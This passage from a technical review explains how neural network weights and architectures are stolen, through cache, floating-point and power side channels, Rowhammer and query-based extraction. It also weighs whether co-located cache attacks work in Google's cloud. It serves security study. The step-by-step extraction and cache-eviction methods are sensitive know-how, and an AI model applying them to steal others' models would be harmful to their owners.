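A sparse program would skip the third step for network B, doing three multiplications instead of four. An attacker who saw every read could tell which weight was zero, but not that the others were 0.5, −1 and 7. Even the zero's position would be hard to find through a real cache, because sixteen neighbouring inputs share a cache line and the program will probably need at least one of them. The published attacks that exploit skipped zeros use side channels other than cache timing.

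The best-known of these attacks, by Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), targeted an accelerator (a chip built to run neural networks) that doesn't write the zeros in a layer's output to memory. Unlike pruning that removes weights, this leaves the weights unchanged. *I Know What You See* (2018), a study of power measurements, reports that an attacker who observes memory accesses during this step can recover the values of the weights.

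Suppose a neuron multiplies an input x by a weight w, adds a constant b, and applies a ReLU. The attacker varies x until the output changes from zero to a positive number, which shows up as an extra write to memory. At that point w × x + b = 0, so the attacker knows the ratio of w to b, but not yet either number.

The attacker in that study watched the traffic between the chip and its external memory, not a cache. According to *CSI Neural Network* (2018), the measurements came from a hardware Trojan, a circuit the researchers had built into the accelerator themselves. The paper also calls the zero pruning a very special design choice.

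Recent Intel server processors seem to have a similar shortcut. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that the processors' AMX unit, which multiplies small blocks of a matrix, runs faster on zeros. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took about 54,000 cycles when no number was zero, 46,000 when half were, and 38,700 when all were.

The attacker sends pairs of inputs to a single-layer network and times the responses. The first input in each pair is a random pattern of 64 zero and non-zero values, and the second swaps the zero and non-zero positions. Changing an input value from zero to non-zero slows the response only if the matching weight isn't zero. If the two response times differ enough, the attacker keeps the slower pattern, then counts how often each position is non-zero across all the patterns kept. Positions with a non-zero weight are non-zero in more than half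 of these patterns, while positions with a zero weight are non-zero in about half.

After 50 minutes, the attack had correctly identified which of the 64 weights were zero. It didn't need a shared cache or the network's answers, but it did need to send chosen inputs. At the same rate, the 165,568 weights of the small network described earlier would take about 90 days, and the attacker would learn only which ones were zero. The timing difference was clearly measurable only when the AMX unit had been idle beforehand, so it might be hard to measure on a busy server.

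### Arithmetic that takes longer for some numbers

A dense network can also leak its weights if the processor takes longer to process certain values. *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels* (Gongye, Fei and Wahl, 2020) used this effect to recover every weight of a small network.

Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a string of digits and an exponent. In the four-byte format, nonzero numbers closer to zero than about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ are called subnormal. Many processors handle them with a slower procedure because they are rare. On an Intel Core i7-7700, an ordinary multiplication took 10 cycles, and one with a subnormal result took 124.

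The attacker sets every input of the network to zero except one, then gradually shrinks that one. If the weight is 0.01, the product becomes subnormal when the input falls below about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁶, and the multiplication takes 114 cycles longer. The attacker divides the subnormal threshold, 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, by that input and gets 0.01. In a layer of 50 neurons, the same input is multiplied by 50 weights, so the layer's running time rises in up to 50 steps, and each step gives the size of one weight.

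This leaves the attacker with a list of weights for each input but without their signs or the neurons they belong to.

1. The attacker uses two non-zero inputs at a time. Additions with very small results are slow too, so the time shows which two weights belong to the same neuron and whether they have the same sign.
2. It works out the actual signs and the neurons' constants by finding out which sums the ReLU sets to zero. For this it has to look at the network's output.
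3. It moves on to the next layer, choosing inputs that make the layers it already knows produce the values it needs.

The attack targeted a network for recognising handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and 42,200 weights in all. It took less than an hour. The recovered first-layer weights were on average more than 99.9% accurate, and the copy classified 96.04% of the test images correctly, the same share as the original.

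This is a far more complete theft than any of the cache attacks achieved, but it needed much more access. The attacker must be able to send any input, read the output, know the architecture, and time each layer precisely. Gongye and colleagues mention the cache only as one way to find out when a layer starts and ends. Even then, the cache would only help time the layer, and the information about the weights would come from the arithmetic.

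Cache timing might not be precise enough to reveal the weights. Cache Telepathy checked the cache every 2,000 cycles, about 17 times as long as the delay that reveals one weight. An attacker could repeat the measurement many times and average the results, but the paper reports no experiment in which the timing came from a cache. The victim also ran without parallel threads, and such threads would have made its timing less regular.

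Programs can switch off subnormal numbers, with some loss of accuracy, and Dizani and colleagues report that AMX isn't vulnerable to this attack. *Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* applies the same effect to networks whose weights can take only two values, and claims that an attacker needs only software.

On simpler chips, ordinary numbers can also leak, even without a cache. *Leaky Nets* (2021) describes an attack on the ATmega328P, a small microcontroller that has no cache. The time this chip takes to multiply two numbers depends on their digits but not on their exponents. The attacker recovers a weight's digits from this time, then uses the timing of the ReLU in the following steps.

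### Taking the weights from memory or from a cable

Other attackers read the weights more directly. *DeepSteal* (2021) uses Rowhammer, the hardware fault that Chen and Liu used to flip bits and damage networks. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the bits near it in the memory chip, so attackers who watch for flips in their own memory can infer the victim's bits.

The attack needs many rounds and recovers only some of the bits, so the attacker trains a substitute network as usual but adds a penalty for any weight whose value conflicts with the leaked bits. For example, if a weight has eight bits and the attacker knows the first two, 64 of the 256 possible values remain, and the attacker uses training to find a good one.

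Like a cache attack, DeepSteal runs as an ordinary program on the victim's machine. But the machine's memory chips must be prone to the fault, and the attacker must know how the weights are arranged in memory. Liu and colleagues describe the target networks as quantized, meaning their weights are rounded to a small set of values.

The Hermes attack extracts a network's weights and architecture without guesswork. A server that runs a network on a GPU, or graphics chip, has to send the chip the weights over a connection called PCIe. Liu and colleagues report that this traffic was unencrypted, so the attackers could record it and extract the network from the recording. To tap the connection, they needed special access to the hardware, which a cloud customer renting part of a machine would not have. Liu and colleagues consider this a stronger assumption than ordinary physical access.

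### Measuring power and electromagnetic signals

Attackers with physical access to a device can also measure its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) explains that both depend on the data, because a chip's transistors switch differently for different numbers. Power traces therefore contain information about the numbers being processed, which cache traces of a dense network lack.

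The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the signal would vary for a series of known inputs, and compares the prediction with the measurements. The predicted quantity is often the number of ones in the binary form of a result. If the true weight is 3 and the inputs are 1, 2, 5 and 11, the products are 3, 6, 15 and 33, which contain two, two, four and two ones. A guess of 5 would give two, two, three and five, so only the last two inputs distinguish the guesses. With noisy measurements, the attacker needs many more inputs and picks the guess whose prediction correlates best with the signal.

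Batina, Bhasin and colleagues report in *SCA Strikes Back* that they recovered the layers, neurons, activation functions and weights of networks on a small device by feeding it known random inputs. Gongye and colleagues object that this attack recovers the weights only to a few decimal places and does not recover the neurons' biases. A later attack, BarraCUDA, used electromagnetic signals to recover exact weights from a GPU of the kind built into robots and cameras.

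In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) argue that recovering a whole network in this way is much harder than the earlier results suggest, even for an attacker with good equipment. By their account, earlier attacks recovered only small numbers of weights, mostly in the first layers, and sometimes assumed that the attacker already knew the preceding weights. They know of none that extracted all the layers of a trained network of realistic depth from such a device. But Mohammadi and colleagues credit one attack, NNLeak, with extracting full networks from AI accelerators, so the claim may depend on which networks count as realistic.

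Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the architecture and measures the chosen signal without noise. Such an attacker would need fewer than ten traces to recover a key for the standard cipher AES. For an eight-layer image network, even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

One reason is rounding. A neuron adds its products to a running total, and in the two-byte format the study used, totals between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.008. If the total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 8, so an attacker can't use the signal to distinguish the two products or the weights behind them. The other reason is that the data varies less in deeper layers, because the network discards unneeded image details. This leaves less variation for an attacker who compares guesses by varying the inputs.

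A thief needs the exact weights less than a code-breaker needs the exact key, because a slightly wrong network can work as well as the original. Qaiss and colleagues therefore also counted how many noise-free traces are needed to make a copy as accurate as the original.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
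| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, so depth seems to be the main difficulty. Three networks are too few to establish a general rule, but within VGG-11 the number of traces also rose steeply from each layer to the next.

Noise made the attack much harder. At a low noise level, the attack on the small network needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000, and at four times that level, 800,000 were not enough. Qaiss and colleagues estimated that the noise in the BarraCUDA measurements was about 200 times the low level. With that much noise and 12.24 million traces, they recovered 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer of EfficientNet-B0, a trained image network. In the second layer, they recovered five of the 288 weights (1.7%).

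These results come from simulations of one method, and the noise estimate is indirect. Qaiss and colleagues could not calculate the noise level from the published data, so they adjusted it until their simulation roughly matched BarraCUDA's success rate. They also suggest that networks using whole numbers may be easier to attack. Their results make full extraction by this method look impractical for now, but don't rule out a better method.

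A partial extraction can still help an attacker. Keeping the recovered layers and training the rest took much less training data to come close to the original network's accuracy than training from scratch.

### After a perfect architecture recovery

Even if a cache attack recovers the architecture of the small network from the beginning without an error, the attacker still lacks all 165,568 weights and the 74 constants. Filling these in at random would produce a network that classifies about one image in ten correctly, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

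The attacker can download most of the weights if the victim built on a public network. Otherwise it needs training data or a second attack. Knowing the architecture helps with the second attack, because Gongye et al. and Qaiss et al. both assume the attacker already has it. But an attacker who can attach a probe to the device can usually learn the architecture from the same signals, so it has little need for cache timing.

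DeepSteal would combine more naturally with DeepCache, since both attacks can run as ordinary programs on the victim's machine. Liu and colleagues expect DeepCache to be combined with a weight-stealing attack like this, and DeepCache would supply the memory layout as well as the architecture. They did not test the combination, which would work only on a machine whose memory chips have the fault DeepSteal exploits.

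## How close is the stolen model to one copied through queries?

A cache attack can accurately reveal a network's architecture but none of its weights. Copying a model through queries usually produces a network that behaves much like the victim's but may have a different architecture. Which method comes closer depends on whether one compares architecture or behavior.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

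*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* separates three goals a thief might have. The first is task accuracy, which means the copy gives the right answers. The second is fidelity, which means it gives the victim model's answers, right or wrong. Functional equivalence is stricter than fidelity because the copy's output has to match the victim's on every possible input, including inputs that nobody would normally send.

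Accuracy and fidelity conflict unless the victim is perfect. Suppose the victim classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. A copy that gives all the same answers, including the ten mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity, while a copy that gets all 100 right has the reverse. A thief who plans to sell a competing service would prefer the second copy. One who wants to fool the victim with adversarial examples, or find out whose records it was trained on, would prefer the first.

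Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights. Doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's outputs. Neither does reordering the neurons in a layer along with their weights. A thief who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which of these versions the victim uses, but all of them work equally well.

Computers round their results, so a real copy will rarely match to the last digit. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore allow a small error. They call two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if

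Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where x is a random input. If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, for example, the two outputs differ by at most 0.001 on at least 99% of inputs. If δ is zero, the limit on the error holds everywhere.

### Two literatures without a common score

The papers on cache attacks use none of these measures. Hong and colleagues count missing and surplus layers, and Liu and colleagues give the share of operators they identified. Yan and colleagues count the remaining candidates, and consider the attack a success if there are reasonably few and their hyper-parameters are the same as the victim's or very similar.

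These are sensible ways to judge an architecture, but they don't predict how a copy will behave. An untrained network with exactly the same layers as the victim agrees with it only by chance. A trained copy with 95% fidelity might have half as many layers as the victim, and would then fail every test in the cache papers.

Surveys of model stealing haven't settled this question. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) compare the performance of query-based attacks only, and describe side-channel attacks as a rather varied group. They also found five other names for fidelity, including "similarity", "agreement" and "extraction accuracy".

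Carlini and colleagues make a direct comparison, writing that a thief can steal a model "with just a cache side-channel", though with less fidelity than their own method achieves. But the comparison rests on a mistake, because they cite an attack by Batina and colleagues, who measured electromagnetic emissions, not a cache.

### Training a copy on the victim's answers

Tramèr and colleagues published an early query-based attack in 2016. According to Carlini and colleagues, the 2016 work trained models to do roughly the same job as the victim, and also fully recovered linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant, which makes it easy to recover. If the thief sends all zeros, the model returns the constant. If the thief then changes one zero to a one, the model returns the constant plus that input's weight. Recovering a model with 784 inputs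 therefore takes 785 queries.

A neural network's parameters are hard to recover through queries, so most thieves train a substitute on the victim model's outputs. Developers call this distillation when they use it to compress their own models. The outputs often include a probability for every class, which carries more information than a label. If the model gives an image a 60% probability of being a wolf and 35% of being a husky, the thief also learns that the model does not separate these two classes clearly.

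*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction* describes a large test of this method. The victim was an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. The thief labeled ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, with the victim's answers. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks on ImageNet's own labels. The table gives the results for their larger copy, a ResNet with 200 layers. The figures are based on the five most likely labels, so they are higher than they would be for the first label alone.

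| Images used | Source of the labels | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | ImageNet | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| 130,000 | Victim | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| 1.3 million | ImageNet | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| 1.3 million | Victim | 94.3% | 96.2% |

The rows with ImageNet's labels, meant as a baseline, also describe a thief who never queries the victim. Trained on all of ImageNet, that thief's copy reached 95.1% fidelity. Using 1.3 million queries would have raised it by only 1.1 percentage points. Most of the agreement came from both networks being good at the same task.

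This is encouraging for an attacker who has only a cache trace, if a large labelled dataset exists for the victim's task. It also suggests the trace is less necessary, because the copies used standard architectures, not the victim's own.

A thief can use far fewer queries on easier tasks. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour images in ten classes, and the victim model trained on it had an accuracy of 95.75%. The thief had the 50,000 training images without their labels, queried the victim on a few, and used a method called MixMatch to guess labels for the rest. With 250 queries, the copy had an accuracy of 88.0% and a fidelity of 88.8%. With 4,000 queries, these rose to 93.3% and 94.0%. Training only on the 4,000 images the victim had labelled gave a fidelity of 87.4%, so using the unlabelled images raised fidelity more than several thousand extra queries did.

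The same paper reports a limit on how closely training can copy a model. The researchers repeated one extraction ten times on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The resulting networks were about 90% accurate and agreed with each other on 93.4% of the test images. Fixing the starting weights and data order raised agreement only to 93.7%, because the graphics chip's calculations vary slightly from run to run.

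Two networks that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of inputs, so 93.4% agreement on ordinary images is less impressive than it sounds. The copies agreed on only 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of random inputs.

Knowing the architecture doesn't remove this limit. The thief in the experiment had the right architecture and data, but the best copy still matched the victim on only about 93% of the images. A thief who gets the architecture from a cache trace but has to find other training data should expect to do no better.

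Language models can be copied in the same way. Zhao and colleagues report that researchers have achieved performance similar to that of GPT-3.5, an early commercial model, with minimal resources. This claim is about task accuracy, and one language model can be as useful as another without giving the same answers.

### Calculating the weights from the outputs

A thief has to recover the weights themselves to get past the limits of training. Carlini and colleagues did this by exploiting the ReLU. As an input changes gradually, the output of a ReLU network changes linearly until a neuron switches on or off, at which point the slope changes. The inputs at which a neuron switches are its critical points.

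Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x + 6y − 4) and the next layer multiplies the result by 5. At x = 2 and y = 0 the sum inside the ReLU is zero, so this is a critical point. If the attacker increases x slightly, the output rises at a rate of 10 per unit. If the attacker decreases x, the output stays at zero. The rate for increasing y is 30. The attacker now knows that the second weight is three times the first, but doesn't know that the weights are 2 and 6. Weights of 1 and 3, a constant of −2 and a multiplier of 10 give the same outputs, so the attacker can use those instead.

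In a real network, other neurons also contribute to the slope. The attacker can see that the slope changes by 10 at this point, but not on which side of that point the neuron is active, and has to work that out separately for each neuron. After recovering the whole first layer, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and repeat the process on the second layer.

The next table gives results for networks with only fully connected layers. "10-20-20-1" means ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output.

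| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest error in any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The copy of the largest network took less than an hour to make. Its output differs from the original's by less than 0.00000004 on any input, a far smaller difference than any trained substitute achieves.

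The abstract also claims that the attack needs a hundred times fewer queries than earlier work, which is roughly right for the networks with two hidden layers. For those with one hidden layer, the attack used two to two and a half times as many queries as the method in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction*, though it was more reliable. The older method's average error in the first layer's weights was only 0.0000009, but about one estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong, and its largest error in Carlini and colleagues' comparison was about 0.3.

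To use the new method, the thief must be able to send any input and receive the full output as a 64-bit number. The thief must also know the architecture beforehand, and all the activation functions must be ReLUs. Carlini and colleagues add that a victim could easily defeat the attack by returning only the most likely label.

Some networks would resist copying even under these conditions. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction* proves that a network can return zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs, which the thief has to find by trial. If each input coordinate can take 256 values, a hidden layer of 12 neurons can force the thief to send on the order of 4.3 billion queries, and every three more neurons multiply that number by 256. Nobody would train such a network for ordinary use, but the proof rules out a query attack that works efficiently on all networks.

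### When the victim returns only a label

Later attacks have removed some of these conditions. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) reviews this progress.

One obstacle was finding each neuron's sign, meaning the side of its boundary on which it is active. Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs, which takes about a million attempts for a layer of 20 neurons but would take about 10⁷⁷ for a layer of 256. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues instead used inputs designed to activate one neuron at a time, and found the signs for a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Recovering the weights in the deeper layers was a separate problem. According to Coqueret and colleagues, attackers could not get beyond the third layer until an improvement in 2025 recovered 95% of the weights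 in every layer of an eight-layer network.

These attacks still need the victim's numerical scores. A thief who receives only labels can't measure a slope, but can look for the boundary where the label changes. This boundary bends only where a neuron switches, so its bends also reveal critical points. Carlini and others (2025) used this method to recover the hidden layers of an image network with about 934,000 weights. Canales-Martínez and others then found a way to recover the last layer, which gave a copy with perfect fidelity.

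Neurons that are on for nearly every input, or off for nearly every input, remain a problem because the attacker rarely sees them switch. Ito and colleagues (2025) showed that the number of queries needed to find such neurons grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

The other problem is max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, so a neuron can switch without any visible effect. Coqueret and colleagues trained a network with four hidden neurons, with and without a max pooling layer. The boundary bent where the neurons switched in the version without pooling, but not in the other.

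Most image networks have pooling layers, and VGG-16 has five. Qaiss and colleagues say that the efficient query attacks don't apply to their convolutional networks, which also store numbers in two bytes instead of eight. The most exact query attacks therefore work only on networks much simpler than those in the cache papers.

### Finding the architecture without a cache

Cache attacks recover architectures, so the fairest comparison is with other ways of recovering them. Queries can reveal some layer sizes very precisely. If a network has one hidden layer and the thief moves the input far enough along a straight line, each hidden neuron switches on or off exactly once, so the number of bends in the output equals the number of neurons. In a deeper network, the output mixes bends from several layers, so the count no longer gives the size of any one layer.

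A similar idea works on language models. In 2024 a group that included Carlini used queries to recover the hidden size and the last layer of a production language model. The hidden size is the number of values that reach the last layer, which turns them into a score for every word in the vocabulary. With 1,000 values, the scores can vary in only 1,000 independent ways, even if there are 50,000 words. An attacker who collects enough answers can count these ways to learn the hidden size. The method doesn't give the number of layers before the last one.

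*A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) mentions a more general approach by Oh and colleagues (2018), who trained a model to recognise other models. Such a model can only distinguish properties that vary among its training examples. GANRED and DeepCache are similarly limited because they match a victim's trace against networks or layers the attacker has already recorded.

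Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, estimate how many layers a network has from the time it takes to answer. Their attacker needs query access and a processor of the same type as the victim's, but doesn't share a cache with the victim. The attacker times many networks of known depth on that processor, fits a statistical model that predicts depth from time, and applies it to the victim's response time.

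A single response time contains much less information than a cache trace. Response time grows with the total number of multiplications, which increases with both the number of layers and their width. In the small network described at the start, doubling the number of filters adds about 442,000 multiplications to the first layer, and an extra layer could easily add as many. The prediction can therefore only work if the victim has roughly the same proportions as the networks the attacker timed.

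Duddu and colleagues use the predicted depth to narrow their search for a substitute network. A second program proposes architectures with that many layers, trains them on the victim's outputs and learns which ones do well. For networks similar to VGG, the best substitute came within 5% of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The substitute is therefore useful, but its layers may not have the same sizes as the victim's.

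Cache attacks are clearly ahead on this measure, since Cache Telepathy also recovers most of the layer sizes. Duddu and colleagues mention an earlier query attack that took 40 days on a GPU to search for a simple seven-layer architecture, even though the attacker already knew the number of layers and the type of each.

### What a thief can do with only a trace

In the complete theft that Yan and colleagues outline, the attacker needs the victim model's answers after the cache attack, both to label the training data and to check each trained candidate against.

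The attacker collects the answers to its queries once and reuses them for every candidate architecture. Narrowing the search from trillions of architectures to 16 therefore saves a lot of computing but doesn't reduce the number of queries.

A thief who can't query the victim model needs another source of labels. For common tasks, the thief can use a public dataset, as the ImageNet results show. But a specialised task, such as finding faults in one manufacturer's parts, would require the thief to gather and label the images, which may have been the most expensive part of the original project.

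The thief also couldn't measure the copy's fidelity without the victim's answers, though they could test its accuracy on their own data. Without those answers, they couldn't tell which candidate has the victim's architecture, only which does best on that data.

Yan and colleagues expect the 16 remaining candidates to perform very much like the victim, because their hyper-parameters are nearly the same. If they are right, a thief who only wants a good network can train any one of the 16 without narrowing the list further. But Yan and colleagues don't report training any of the candidates, so this expectation is untested.

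The thief's other source of weights is a public model, if the victim's owner adapted one and the thief picks the right published version. The copy could then be much more faithful than one trained from scratch, because any frozen layers would be identical to the victim's.

### VGG-16 with and without queries

In its usual form, VGG-16 has 138.3 million weights, which take up about 550 megabytes. A cache attack on OpenBLAS narrows its convolutional layers to 16 candidate architectures but recovers none of the weights.

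For VGG-16, Yan and colleagues report measurements only for the convolutional layers. These 13 layers have 14.7 million weights, or 11% of the total. The other 123.6 million are in the three fully connected layers, the first of which has 102.8 million. An error there could change the size of the copy far more than an error in any convolutional layer, although it wouldn't necessarily make the copy less accurate.

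A thief with query access could train a VGG-16 on the victim's answers. The closest published comparison, the larger ResNet on ImageNet, suggests that this would take somewhere between 100,000 and a few million queries. The copy would agree with the victim on most ordinary images but have quite different weights.

Recovering VGG-16's weights directly is not yet feasible. Carlini and colleagues used about 30 queries per weight on their largest network. At that rate, VGG-16 would take about four billion queries, and the number could well grow faster than the network. The attack would also require removing the pooling layers, which hide the bends it needs.

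So neither a cache trace nor any published query attack can reproduce this particular network. In practice, a thief can train a copy either on public labels, which needs no queries, or on the victim's answers, which usually makes the copy somewhat more faithful. The trace helps with both by supplying a good design, but a thief who picks another good design from the literature might do nearly as well.

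### Combining queries with a side channel

Several limits on query attacks come from assuming that the attacker sees only the victim's inputs and outputs. These limits don't apply in the same form to an attacker who can also observe something inside the victim while sending queries. Coqueret and colleagues built such an attack for a victim that returns only labels.

In an electromagnetic attack, the attacker holds a probe near a microcontroller and records its emissions while it runs the network. The signal during the ReLU differs slightly depending on whether a neuron is on or off. The attacker sends random inputs and uses a standard clustering program to sort the resulting signals into two groups. Even before learning which group is which, the attacker can tell whether a neuron is in the same state for two different inputs.

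That is enough to find critical points one neuron at a time.

1. The attacker tries random inputs until two of them put the neuron in different states.
2. It tests the input halfway between them, keeps the half in which the state changes, and repeats. Twenty rounds narrow the distance to less than a millionth of what it was.
3. It collects enough of these points to calculate the neuron's weights, up to scaling, and uses the same signals to work out the sign.
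4. It moves on to the next layer, treating the outputs of the recovered layers as inputs.

The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker trains it on the labels collected during the attack. The attacker always knows which neuron a critical point belongs to, because the attack divides the network into single layers. Pooling can't hide a neuron's switching, because the probe detects it before pooling.

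Coqueret and colleagues recovered a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters at 93.2% fidelity. The network had nearly twice as many parameters as the largest one recovered by an earlier label-only attack. They also recovered a shortened version of MobileNetv1, an image network with convolutions and pooling, at 88.4% fidelity. Adversarial examples made using the two copies fooled the originals in more than 95% of cases.

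These fidelities are no higher than those of some trained substitutes, such as the CIFAR-10 copy that reached 94.0% with 4,000 queries. But the attacker who trained that copy had the victim's training images and received a probability for each class. Coqueret and colleagues' attacker had only labels and no data from the training or test sets, but had a probe and knew the architecture.

| Method | What it recovers | What it needs | What it leaves open |
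|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRecon | Kind, number and order of layers | Co-location and a shared library | Layer sizes, weights |
| Cache Telepathy | Layer sizes, with 16 candidates for VGG-16 | Co-location and a known library | The right candidate, weights |
| DeepCache | Operators and the layout of the weights | Co-location, the victim's compiler, triggered runs | Some connections, values of the weights |
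| Timing of responses | Approximate depth | Queries and the same type of processor | Layer sizes, weights |
| Training on answers | A network with similar behaviour | Queries and suitable inputs | The architecture, the original weights |
| Direct recovery from scores | All weights, up to scaling | The architecture, chosen inputs, precise outputs | Large networks, networks with pooling |
| Labels with an electromagnetic probe | Weights of small and medium networks | The architecture, chosen inputs, access to the device | Exact last layer, large networks |

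Cache timing could not replace the probe in this attack. Coqueret and colleagues targeted a version of the ReLU that takes the same time whether the neuron is on or off, and its memory accesses shouldn't depend on the neuron's state either. Even if its timing or memory accesses did depend on that state, an attacker who checks the cache every 2,000 cycles could not follow individual neurons.

A cache attack could supply the architecture, which both direct methods in the table assume the attacker already knows. But the two kinds of attack suit networks of different sizes. Cache Telepathy works best on large matrices and counts filters in strips of 24. If a library handled fully connected layers in the same way, a layer of 10 neurons and a layer of 20 would each fill one strip and look the same. The attacker would then have 24 possible sizes for each hidden layer, or 576 combinations for the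 10-20-20-1 network. Trying them all might still be feasible with a direct attack that takes less than an hour on a much larger network.

For larger networks, an attacker could combine the two methods as Yan and colleagues propose, by taking the architecture from the cache and training it on the victim's answers. Duddu and colleagues likewise suggest using their search program after a cache attack. Neither group reports carrying out the full theft, so no one has yet measured the fidelity of a copy that started from a cache trace.

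## Would the attacks work in a real shared cloud?

DeepRecon, Cache Telepathy and DeepCache ran on laptop, workstation and desktop processors, and none of the three papers reports an attack on a commercial service. To steal an architecture from a cloud customer, an attacker would need:

- a program of its own on the victim's physical machine
- a cache that both programs share, and a way to push the victim's lines out of it
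- shared memory pages, if it uses Flush+Reload
- knowledge of the software that runs the network
- a trace that stays readable while other customers use the same cache

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) showed in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* that an attacker on Google's cloud can read another customer's cache activity without sharing memory pages with them. They stole a cryptographic secret, not a neural network, so it is uncertain whether the same method would reveal a network's architecture.

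### The laboratory machines

| Attack | Processor | Victim's software | What the set-up gave the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRecon | Laptop (Intel i7-4600M) | TensorFlow | One operating system, with shared library pages |
| Cache Telepathy | Workstation (four-core Intel Xeon) | OpenBLAS or MKL, on a single thread | One operating system, with shared pages for Flush+Reload |
| DeepCache | Desktop (Intel i7-9700K) | DNN executables | The victim's compiler, and huge pages for the last-level attack |

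Unlike the programs in these tests, two cloud customers' programs usually run in separate virtual machines or containers, which are isolated environments that hold a program and the files it needs.

A cloud server is also much noisier. Zhao and colleagues found that other programs accessed a randomly chosen cache set 11.5 times per millisecond on Google's servers, compared with 0.29 times on a quiet machine of their own. An attacker would gain little by waiting for night, since the noise caused nearly as much trouble between three and five in the morning. The researchers suspect that the provider moves work onto fewer machines when demand falls, which would keep those machines equally busy.

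### Landing on the victim's machine

Yan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could use methods from earlier research to run a program on the victim's processor. They argued that cloud machine learning services make this easier, because Amazon SageMaker and Google ML Engine let customers upload their own code. An attacker can pose as a customer, and the software that assigns programs to machines will have difficulty distinguishing the attacker from a real one. Liu and colleagues likewise assumed that the DeepCache attacker was already running an ordinary program on the victim's processor.

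Zhao and colleagues had better evidence, from an earlier study of Google's Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in containers and starts more containers when demand rises. The study showed how an attacker can place its own containers on the same machines as a chosen victim's. If the victim ran on several machines, the attacker could reach a large share of them. To steal an architecture, the attacker needs to reach only one machine, since every copy of a service normally runs the same network.

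The attacker may have to start containers on many machines to find the victim, and pays for the processor time those containers use. The attacker also has to work quickly, because a container on such a service typically lasts from a few minutes to a few tens of minutes.

The attacks don't work if outsiders can't run code on the victim's machine. A firm that owns its servers, or rents whole machines from a cloud company, doesn't share their caches with other customers.

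### An attack between two customers of Google's cloud

The victim in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was a container that signed messages with OpenSSL 1.0.1e, an outdated version of a widely used cryptographic library. They chose this version because its signing routine has a known cache leak. Each signature uses a new secret 571-bit number, called a nonce. An attacker who learns enough bits from several nonces can calculate the private key.

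The attack recovered a median of 81% of the nonce bits and took 19 seconds on average, not counting the time needed to find the victim's machine. The attacker had no special privileges but could make the victim sign messages by sending requests.

The first obstacle was that older attacks relied on an inclusive last-level cache, which Intel dropped from its server processors starting with the Skylake-SP generation. These processors instead track lines that are only in private caches with a shared directory called the snoop filter. When an entry leaves the directory, the processor also removes the corresponding line from the private cache. The attacker can therefore fill sets of the directory with its own entries and watch for the victim to displace them, much as with an inclusive cache.

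The attacker also had to find addresses for each set without huge pages. With ordinary four-kilobyte pages, the attacker knows where an address lies within a page but not where the page lies in physical memory. On the processor most common in Cloud Run, the address could therefore belong to any of 896 sets. A page has 64 lines, so there are 64 × 896 = 57,344 sets in all, seven times as many as in the i5-3470's last-level cache.

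The attacker finds suitable addresses by trial. It loads one line, reads a group of other addresses, and checks whether the line is still in the cache. If another customer pushes the line out during the test, the attacker draws the wrong conclusion. The best existing method found the addresses for a set 98.8% of the time on the quiet machine but only 56.0% on Cloud Run, where it also took 24 times as long. At that rate, preparing every set would take 14.6 hours, but Cloud Run stops a program after at most one hour.

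Zhao and colleagues made the search faster in two ways. They first discarded addresses that were in a different set of the smaller second-level cache from the target line, since these can't share its set in the last-level cache either. This left about one address in sixteen. They then used a binary search. If the first 100 addresses on a list push the line out and the first 50 don't, the last address needed is between the 51st and the 100th. Repeated halving finds that address, and the attacker then searches for the next one.

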